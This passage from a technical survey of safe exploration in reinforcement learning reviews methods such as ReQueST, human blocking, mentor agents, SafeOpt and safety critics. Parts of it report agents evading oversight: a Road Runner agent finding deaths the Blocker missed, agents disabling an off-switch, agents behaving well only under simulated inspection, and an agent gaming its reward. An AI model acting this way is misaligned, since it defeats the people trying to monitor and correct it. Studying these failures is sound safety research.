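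Pessimism can make AUP less cautious, because the penalty is a difference between two values. If the person rarely let the robot stand still next to a vase, the robot has little data on the no-op there and none on breaking the vase. Pessimism lowers both values to 0, so the penalty for breaking the vase is also 0. To be cautious, the designer would have to be pessimistic about the difference itself, by assuming the largest penalty that the data allow.

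### Logs without disasters

A careful operator's logs may contain no accidents. A pessimistic agent trained on them can still be safe, because it avoids whatever the operator never did. But it can't distinguish disasters from harmless actions that are also missing from the logs. It rates dropping a vase no lower than opening an unfamiliar cupboard, so it leaves many useful things undone.

Even for familiar actions, the absence of accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the robot crossed the rug 3,000 times without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The operator may also have sent the robot across only after checking for the toddler. If the robot's sensors didn't record the toddler, the logs contain thousands of safe crossings but no record of the check that made them safe. Pessimism about rarely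 tried actions doesn't help here, because the logs contain plenty of examples of crossing the rug.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues raise another objection in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Without a simulator, the only way to test an agent trained on logs is to run it in the real world, so it may be impossible to estimate its safety without risking an accident.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

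*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which asks a person to judge an agent's hypothetical mistakes so that the agent doesn't have to make them in reality. The method is designed for cases where a person knows which outcomes are good and which are unsafe but can't express this as a reward function.

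The agent first learns a model of the world from recorded experience. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and estimates the likelihood of any trajectory (a sequence of states and actions).

Next, the agent invents trajectories to ask about. It searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a person's answer would be, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's likelihood under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. The agent uses four versions of $J$. They favour trajectories on which several reward models disagree, trajectories with a high predicted reward, trajectories with a low predicted reward, and trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled. A high predicted reward is worth checking because the prediction may be wrong, and a low one because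 it brings up dangers that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches.

The person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and the agent retrains its reward models on these labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the models have learned. The agent acts only after that, using the world model to plan ahead and choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward.

In the navigation test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It trained from the corner near the goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, near the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with agents that could request labels only for places they had visited. Those agents never learned about the trap and failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The first demonstrations ran up and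 to the right towards the goal, so the reward model at first predicted that going further in that direction, towards the trap, would be even better. One of ReQueST's early queries exposed this mistake, and the label "neutral" corrected it.

The second test was Car Racing, a video game seen from above, where the agent had to learn from images. Driving onto new road was good and leaving the road was unsafe. ReQueST again beat the agents that asked only about real driving, mainly because those agents' questions lacked variety and rarely involved leaving the road. Removing the questions about low predicted reward reduced ReQueST's performance the most. Reddy and colleagues report that, across their experiments, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the alternatives.

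These were favourable conditions. In both tests, a program that knew the true rewards stood in for the person. In the navigation test, the researchers wrote the world model by hand and let the agent's queries include jumps straight to any point on the map, which no real robot could make. When the starting corner stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

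For Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues trained the world model on the driving of random policies, so the agent avoided dangerous experience while learning the rewards but not while learning how the world works. They acknowledge this and argue that one round of risky data collection could serve many later tasks. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations by experts instead.

### ReQueST with human explorers

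Rahtz and colleagues tried the safer option. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere and try everything without falling off or touching the blocks. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 trajectories for the world model. Another contractor spent ten hours watching 700 imagined clips and drawing a curve under each, showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. This contractor was told to draw the lowest value as soon as the agent came close to the edge or a block.

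| Agent in the cliff version | Apples eaten, of 3 | Safety record |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than the standard agent |
| Standard reinforcement learner | 3 | At least 900 falls in training |
| Random actions | 1 | Fell in about half of test runs |

The contractors accidentally caused every fall during ReQueST's training. To test whether the agent needed those falls, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained one, retrained the world model and collected new labels. The new agent was about as safe as the original. Because the contractors marked the approach to the edge as bad, the agent could learn to stay away without seeing a fall. This is the best evidence among these studies that an agent can learn to avoid a disaster that does not appear in its training data.

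In the version with the blocks, the standard agent moved them apart to give itself a permanently high reward and hardly ate any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task.

The method depends on visible signs that danger is approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe turns to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest that a robot might learn by dropping plastic cups first. People must also recognise the danger when they see it, and enough of them must be able to explore safely, which would be difficult when flying a helicopter.

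The "real" arena was a computer program, so the researchers could choose the reward model's settings by how well the resulting agents performed there. A real robot's designers could not do this, and the researchers' count of unsafe events leaves out those trials. They had hoped that a learned simulator would let designers test an agent before release, which would answer their own objection to offline learning. But their simulator wasn't accurate enough, and long imagined sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes for a 15-second episode, even with 50 processors.

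### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) let the agent explore while a person checks each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions from the recorded examples, then takes over the checking and continues it for as long as the agent runs.

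They tested the scheme on three Atari games, with Saunders and Sastry as the overseers for the first four and a half hours of play. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

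In Road Runner the scheme reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at that rate an agent still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. An earlier Blocker had done much worse. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat the first level and score more points, so it could gain from deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. After 16 million frames it found a way to die unblocked, by running along the top of the screen and waiting in the corner for the Coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues found mistakes in the labels of their 20,000 training frames, and 20 minutes of corrections reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

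Agents that received large negative rewards for catastrophes, but were not blocked from causing them, went on causing them at a low rate. In Pong, the network kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

The overseer's time is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, $0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$ comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. So a careful agent costs more to supervise than a reckless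 one. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a game with dangers scattered over many rooms would need at least a year of watching, and they concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale.

The overseers also had an easy job, because a different action at the last moment could prevent each catastrophe in the three games. This would not work for delayed harm, such as the flood from a running tap.

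Supervision still takes a lot of people's time. *UniIntervene++* (2026) surveys current methods for training real robots with human takeovers and finds that most rely on an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It proposes giving these jobs to a second agent, with a person as backup. The second agent learns at the same time as the robot, so it also needs a warm-up.

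### Agents that take the supervisor into account

An agent that trains under a supervisor may learn to rely on the supervisor's interventions or to avoid them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that which of these it learns depends on the learning algorithm.

Suppose a supervisor always pulls a car back when it is about to leave the road. Q-learning values a position near the edge by the best action the car could take there, so the estimate doesn't depend on the supervisor. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the next action instead. In the version that Langlois and Everitt call empirical Sarsa, this is the action actually carried out, so the estimate includes the supervisor's corrections and driving along the edge looks safe. The car may then drive off the road when the supervisor is absent. Their virtual Sarsa uses the action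 the agent's own policy would have chosen, so it ignores the corrections, as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies keep the policies that earn the most reward, so the corrections fully affect which policies they select.

They proved these results for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa in small worlds, then tested all four algorithms in three settings. In the first, the agent could disable its off-switch. In the second, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made many of its later actions random. In the third, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting the agent do a real task, and stopped the agent if the simulated version exploited a flaw in the reward.

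| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky | With a simulated inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Exploits the flaw everywhere and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Exploits the flaw everywhere and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task, which nobody inspects |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves well in simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality |

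Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that get caught, even though these agents get less reward, because their behavior makes the flaw in the reward obvious. The drawback is that agents that ignore overrides also ignore damage to themselves, as in the whisky example.

The usual condition for Q-learning to converge is that the agent keeps trying every action. A perfect supervisor prevents this, so the agent's estimate for a blocked action never changes from its initial value. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by penalising the action that the agent had proposed. But when the agent learns from its proposed actions, its estimates include the supervisor's effects as part of the environment, so even Q-learning learns to avoid being blocked. The agent can do that by behaving well or, as in Road Runner, by finding something that the Blocker misses.

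### Asking a mentor

With a mentor, the agent itself decides when it needs help. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent either act directly or delegate the step to an advisor, whose action it then observes. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

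- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the best long-run reward still available.
- The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

The first condition is so strict that no human surgeon would meet it, but the second is mild, since an advisor could act badly most of the time and still meet it, as long as no mistake is permanent.

The advisor never enters a trap, so any action it might take is safe. The agent samples a hypothesis, works out the best action under it, and takes that action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. After each step, it updates the probability of each hypothesis and drops any that become too unlikely.

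In the problem with the two identical buttons, the agent starts with two hypotheses. For each button, there is a world in which the advisor would never press it, so the agent delegates. Once the advisor presses a button, the agent can rule out one hypothesis and press the good button itself from then on. The advisor's choice gives the agent information it could not safely get by itself. If the advisor often waits instead of pressing a button, the agent may have to delegate about $1/\epsilon$ times.

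Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret, measured against the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero as its planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. Total regret grows at most as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows at most as the horizon to the power 1/4. An agent with a horizon 10,000 times longer therefore needs only about ten times as many delegations. Both bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

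Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume much less about the world. Their agent considers a countable set of world models, which can be large enough to include every environment that a computer could simulate. It gives each a probability and takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. Calling that set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$, it follows the policy

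$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$. In other words, it maximises its reward in the worst world that it still takes seriously. To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better there than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also does so whenever its own worst case is 0.

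With probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks goes to 0. The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world. For the proof, Cohen and Hutter imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and then gives no reward forever. The number $c_E$ is the initial probability of this second world divided by $w$. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can count against the second world any more than against the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second world stays in the set, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of 0, and the agent chooses another plan or asks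 the mentor.

A side-effect method would ideally provide this, because the designer doesn't have to describe $E$. The designer does have to choose $\beta$, however. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. A designer who can't describe the catastrophe can't calculate $c_E$ either, and raising $\beta$ to be safe makes the agent ask the mentor more often. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor takes every action, in effect a supervised warm-up, would raise $w$.

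The theorem holds however skilled the mentor is, as long as the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers. But the mentor could still cause the catastrophe. The theorem also gives no limit on how many questions the agent asks before the probability approaches 0. The agent requires far too much computation to build unless its set of models is very simple.

Both agents also gain some protection against side effects that don't affect their rewards. Kosoy's agent acts alone only when it believes that the mentor might do the same, and Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never does anything that the mentor would never do. If the mentor never drops vases, the agent probably won't either. This argument is weaker if the mentor is clumsy, because something the mentor does once in a thousand times still counts as something it might do.

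Plaut and colleagues later removed Kosoy's restriction to a finite number of states. Their agent measures how far its current state is from earlier ones where the mentor took the action it is considering, and asks the mentor for help if none is close enough. This works only if a safe action in one state is nearly as safe in similar states, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Under these conditions, the agent's average regret compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate of questions. But the bound on the number of questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension and 534,000 for ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the agent would need a very compact description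 of what it sees.

### What people must know and who pays

All four approaches take knowledge from people, at different times and in different forms:

| Approach | What people must know beforehand | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How to do the job, or something close to it | The operators, and anyone hurt in the accidents on record |
| Imagined behaviour | How to explore safely and recognise danger on a screen | Those who explore and label |
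| Blocking | When an action is about to cause harm, and what to do instead | The overseer, and bystanders if the Blocker misses something |
| Mentor | How to act safely wherever the agent may ask | The mentor, who has to be available at any time, and bystanders if the mentor is wrong |

The work can be long and unpleasant. Rahtz and colleagues describe their contractors' work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness.

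None of these experiments trained a side-effect penalty, but the Pong figures allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to supervise AUP's warm-up. At 0.8 seconds per step, an overseer would need about 18 hours for the 80,000 random steps in the first gridworlds and 244 hours, or six working weeks, for the 1.1 million steps of preparation in SafeLife. That much supervision would be practical for an expensive robot.

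However, if the overseer blocks every attempt to break a vase, AUP lacks the data it needs. The robot never observes that a broken vase makes its auxiliary rewards harder to earn, so its estimate for breaking one stays at the starting value. Careful operators and mentors cause the same problem, because they don't break vases either. The robot learns that a person objects to the action, but an AUP penalty depends only on the action's effect on auxiliary rewards. A designer could add the person's objections to the reward as a separate penalty, as Saunders and colleagues did. That would protect the vases that somebody had thought to object to, but the robot would still have to learn the AUP penalty for breaking the rest.

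## Taking the first actions in the real world

An agent that has trained in simulation or on recorded data still has wrong estimates when it reaches the real world, and it can correct some of them only by acting. Its designers can decide which actions it tries first, what stops a bad one, and how much damage a bad one can do.

### Growing a region known to be safe

A very cautious agent starts with a few actions already known to be safe and expands that set in small steps. Researchers developed this idea in Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding a machine's best setting in few trials. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, tries only settings that it can certify as safe beforehand. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

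Let $f(x)$ be a safety score for setting $x$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. SafeOpt assumes a smoothness limit $L$, known as a Lipschitz constant, so that the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two settings. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the rule by which the certified region $S_t$ grows:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{\, x' : \ell_t(x) - L\, d(x,x') \ge h \,\right\}$$

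Here $\ell_t(x)$ is the lowest score that setting $x$ could plausibly have, given the measurements so far, and $d$ is the distance between settings.

Suppose a robot starts braking 40 cm before the top of the cellar stairs, and its designers want to know how fast it may drive. The score is the gap between the stopped robot and the edge, which must be at least 5 cm. They can measure the gap to within 2 cm, and they assume that it changes by at most 2 cm for every 0.01 m/s of speed. At 0.20 m/s they measure 30 cm, so the true gap is at least 28 cm. That is 23 cm more than required, so the speed can rise by 0.115 m/s. The designers can therefore certify every speed up to 0.315 m/s from one measurement, without the robot having driven faster than 0.20 m/s.

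| Speed tested (m/s) | Measured gap | Lowest possible gap | Certified up to (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 cm | 28 cm | 0.315 |
| 0.31 | 16 cm | 14 cm | 0.355 |
| 0.35 | 9 cm | 7 cm | 0.360 |
| 0.36 | 7 cm | 5 cm | 0.360 |

The steps get shorter as the gap narrows. The robot goes no faster than 0.36 m/s, even if slightly higher speeds are safe, because the remaining 2 cm might be measurement error.

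SafeOpt tests the most uncertain of the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, rather than simply pushing towards the edge. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety scores at once.

### When the smoothness limit is wrong

The limit in the stairs example assumes that the wheels grip. If they start to slide at 0.305 m/s, the gap may shrink from 17 cm to nothing almost at once. In that case the robot falls down the stairs on its second trial, because the rule allowed 0.31 m/s based on the measurement at 0.20 m/s, which could not have shown the designers that the wheels would slide.

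Designers can't find $L$ by experiment either. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the trials needed to estimate it would already have to be safe. A designer can pick a huge $L$ to be careful, but if $L$ is 25 cm per 0.01 m/s, the first measurement would extend the safe region by less than 0.01 m/s. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that worst-case limits are typically so large that they prevent expansion.

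Most versions of SafeOpt need a second number that is even harder to get. When measurement errors have no fixed limit, the algorithm calculates $\ell_t$ by subtracting $\beta$ standard deviations from its best estimate of the score. The correct $\beta$ depends on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function can vary. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to derive a limit on this norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as setting $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4.

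They tested how this shortcut affects safety. They generated a function at random, gave SafeOpt an $L$ 10% above the function's steepest slope, and set $\beta$ to 2. In 2,862 of 10,000 runs, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting. Since $L$ was valid, the shortcut with $\beta$ caused these failures.

For safety, their own algorithm, LoSBO, relies on $L$ and a fixed limit on measurement error, as in the stairs example, and doesn't need the norm. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applied this approach to a real safety-critical problem. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but estimates it from data, and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm. LoSBO is easier to trust, but only where an engineer can say how fast the score could change.

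### Requiring a way back

SafeOpt can jump from one setting to another, but a robot in a house has to travel, and it may not be able to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* adds two conditions for this case. A state joins the region $\hat{S}_t$ only if

$$s \in S_t \,\cap\, R^{\text{reach}}(\hat{S}_{t-1}) \,\cap\, \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat{S}_{t-1})$$

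The smoothness rule must certify the state, and the robot must be able to reach it in one step from the old region and return through certified states. The rule could certify a dry, level cellar floor even if the robot had no certified way back.

With a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy. The proof requires a safe starting region, valid bounds on smoothness and norm, and exact knowledge of where each action leads.

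On a 120-by-70-metre map of Mars, a simulated rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. A version without the return condition got stuck. But the researchers set $\beta$ to 2, the shortcut that later failed in Fiedler and colleagues' tests, and aimed for safety at each step instead of over the whole run. They also had to tune their terrain model to get both safety and useful exploration, which would be difficult before a first landing.

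### Safety critics

A robot with cameras and a dozen joints has too many states to certify each one as safe. The agent instead uses a safety critic, a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to failure, to block or replace risky actions.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed training the critic where failure is cheap. They suggested simulation, slow movement, practice with a person present, or records of past accidents. Their critic learns much as Q-learning does:

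$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \left(1 - I(s)\right) \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[ Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a') \right]$$

$I(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. An action that makes failure certain $k$ steps later scores $\gamma^k$. At a discount factor of 0.9, certain failure five steps away scores 0.59, so the critic can flag the action well before the last moment, which OATML's blocker could not do. Certain failure 22 steps away scores just under 0.1, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would go ahead. This is harmless if the agent can still turn back a few steps later, but some actions are irreversible.

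The critic needs examples of failure, but it overestimates risk if they come from a clumsy agent. If the agent moves at random after stepping onto a bridge, the critic learns that even a careful first step is very dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on recent runs in which it was already blocking actions, so that it estimated the risk for a cautious agent.

All the experiments were simulated. A four-legged robot with a critic practised at 0.3 m/s, then learned to run at 0.4 m/s and fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as one without a critic. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell 1% of the time. When a robot hand turned a cube, the critic reduced drops but made the hand so cautious that it performed worse than one without a critic.

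*Learning to be Safe* also proves that every policy the agent tries will keep its discounted probability of failure below the threshold, under four conditions:

- The critic is exactly right about every state and action it has experienced.
- Its training covered every state and action that the agent meets in the new task.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
- An action that can cause failure directly does so with more than some minimum probability.

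The second condition assumes away most of the simulation gap, including any danger that the simulator left out.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic that deliberately overestimates risk. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The two adjustments roughly cancel for familiar actions, while unfamiliar ones keep a high estimate. Methods that learn from logs apply the same pessimism by lowering their estimates for unfamiliar actions, because those estimates measure expected reward instead of danger.

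With high probability, the chance of failure under each new policy is at most

$$\chi + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

$\chi$ is the failure probability the designer allows, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, and $\Delta$ is the average overestimate. $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy makes in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the second term is about 140, although no probability can exceed 1. The bound is then uninformative unless a large overestimate offsets this term or a much smaller policy update shrinks it.

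In simulated tasks, the method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods. Even with $\chi$ set to 0, however, Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few failures, mostly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Average failures fell below the threshold after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each. They state that an agent that learns about danger only from its own failures has to fail a few times.

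### Newer critics and a cautious policy to fall back on

A critic's estimate depends on who acts next. It may be right for the policy that the agent had yesterday and wrong for today's. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid this problem with SOOPER, which always asks what would happen if a fixed, cautious policy took over after the next action. That policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent may take its own action $a_t$ only if

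$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_{\text{cautious}}(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the safety cost so far, $Q_{\text{cautious}}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and $d$ is the budget. Ignoring the discount, an agent that has spent 4 of a budget of 10 may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5, but must hand over control if the estimate is 7.

The agent also practises in its own learned model of the world. Each practice run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would go on to earn. It therefore has a reason to find better routes that don't trigger the takeover.

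Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. They assume that the cautious policy is safe, that the agent's set of plausible worlds contains the real one, and that the designers know several smoothness limits. The budget applies to an average, so a single run can exceed it. In five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout learning.

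Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, built a critic that estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or the evidence too thin, a recovery policy moves the robot somewhere safer. They tested it on a real arm learning to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours:

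| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| Critic in the style of Srinivasan and colleagues | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and evidence | 15 | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from checking the evidence, which suggests that the older critics were often wrong in unfamiliar situations. Still, 15 events per session works out to one every 12 minutes. The critic caught only 57% of unsafe attempts when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee, and they needed 50 failed attempts at each task to set the thresholds before live learning began.

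*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses an ensemble of critics to predict falls in humanoid robots earlier than a competing predictor does, leaving more time to intervene.

### Why a trained agent gets worse when live learning begins

Safety critics limit the agent's actions. The agent's own value estimates can also go wrong when it starts learning in the real world, causing it to lose skills it already had.

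*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines agents trained on logs. Pessimistic training gives these agents very low estimates of the value of unfamiliar actions. Suppose an action earns nothing now but leads to a state worth 10, so at a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 9. If the agent values the unfamiliar action it takes next at only 2, the update pulls its estimate for the first action down towards 1.8. The error then spreads to earlier states, which the paper calls a "downward spiral". On a simulated kitchen task, two standard algorithms almost stopped succeeding once they no longer trained on the logs, and neither recovered.

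Agents trained in simulation can get worse for the opposite reason. They seek out actions that the simulator overrated, and the real robot ends up in states where the estimates are too high. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, explain the decline with a lower bound on the total improvement after $N$ updates:

$$\text{total improvement} \ge \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t \left( A_n(s_t,a_t) - 2\,|\epsilon_n(s_t,a_t)| \right) \right]$$

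The improvement is the gain in expected return, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what the agent does after update $n$. $A_n$ is an action's advantage over the policy's behaviour before that update, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the action's estimated value. If an action has an advantage of 1 point and an error of 0.6, it contributes −0.2, and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning, first has the agent run its old policy unchanged for 5,000 steps. The agent then discards the old logs and starts learning from the new records with an ordinary live algorithm, without pessimism. The new records show what the old policy earns in the situations the agent now meets, which recalibrates its Q-values. Zhou and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance than existing methods, including those that kept the old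 data.

### Fine-tuning on three real robots

As and colleagues tested several such choices in more than 100 training runs on real machines. All three robots started with policies trained in simulation:

| Robot | Task | Weakness before live learning | Live learning without a warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda arm | Find and lift a cube, using camera images | Reached the cube but often failed to lift it | Succeeded |
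| Unitree Go1, four-legged | Follow joystick commands | Had trained on a limited range of speeds | Much worse |
| Race car | Park at a goal quickly | Often overshot | Much worse |

The warm start was short. The car needed 1,250 steps, about 21 seconds of driving at 60 steps per second.

Even after a warm start, none of the three robots improved with standard training, in which the agent updates its policy every time it updates its value estimates. The agent therefore keeps acting on estimates that it hasn't yet corrected. All three robots learned when the researchers updated the policy only once for every 20 value updates, and in smaller steps. The arm reached an almost perfect success rate after roughly ten minutes, including the time people spent resetting it.

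Keeping data from earlier real-world trials also helped on every robot. The old data made up half of each training batch at first, and its share then fell to zero. This fits reasonably well with Zhou and colleagues' finding that old data stabilises the start of live learning but slows it later.

Go1 policies trained with domain randomisation in 128 or 8,192 simulated copies did equally well in simulation, but the one trained in 128 copies was less stable on the real robot.

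Recalibrating an agent for performance doesn't make it safe. A warm start repeats the old policy's behavior, so if that policy knocks over vases, the agent will knock them over for thousands of steps. The warm start also doesn't correct the values of actions the old policy never takes. An AUP agent could recalibrate its auxiliary values in the same way and still have the simulator's estimate for dropping a vase. In the study on the three robots, people were still responsible for safety.

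### Speed limits, barriers and recovery

Physical limits, such as a speed limit, keep working when a learned estimate is wrong. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot moving at 0.4 m/s carries 78% more energy into a collision than it would at 0.3 m/s. Slow movement also gives a person more time to press the stop button. But a slow robot doesn't learn how it slides at high speed, so designers have to raise the limit in stages and treat each stage as partly new.

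A gate across the cellar stairs protects the robot regardless of its critic's estimates. The forbidden areas on the motherboard were only labels defining what the critic should treat as unsafe, so the arm could still enter them.

A recovery policy is useful only if it works from the states where the robot needs it. Shithil and Liu trained theirs on 200 recoveries in which a person steered the arm back from near failure, because letting the arm practise there alone could have caused damage. Leave No Trace, a method from 2017, trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting position and switches to that policy when the robot enters an unsafe state.

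A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. In the simulations of *SafeExplorer* (2026), recovery policies reduced falls by a factor of 2 to 21 on three robots, counting the falls that occurred while training the recovery policies. On a fourth robot, the worst recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as ordinary training and stopped the robot from learning its task. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring how often a recovery policy prevents a fall before using it in training.

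Having people do the resets creates a less obvious problem. Someone can put the robot back at its starting point, but a vase it broke stays broken. If a helper instead replaces each broken vase while the robot is still running, the AUP penalty for breaking one is too small, just as it would be for cups that a shelf always catches.

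## Deciding when the warm-up is over

AUP's warm-ups ended on a fixed schedule, whether or not the estimates were accurate by then. Designers need evidence that the estimates are accurate before relying on the penalty in a house.

### Comparing predictions with results

The most direct test compares the return the agent predicted with the return it then received. The designers freeze the estimates, run new episodes, and subtract the average return from the average prediction. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) measures overestimation this way. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on DQN agents in 57 Atari games and found that the agents overestimated their returns in every one.

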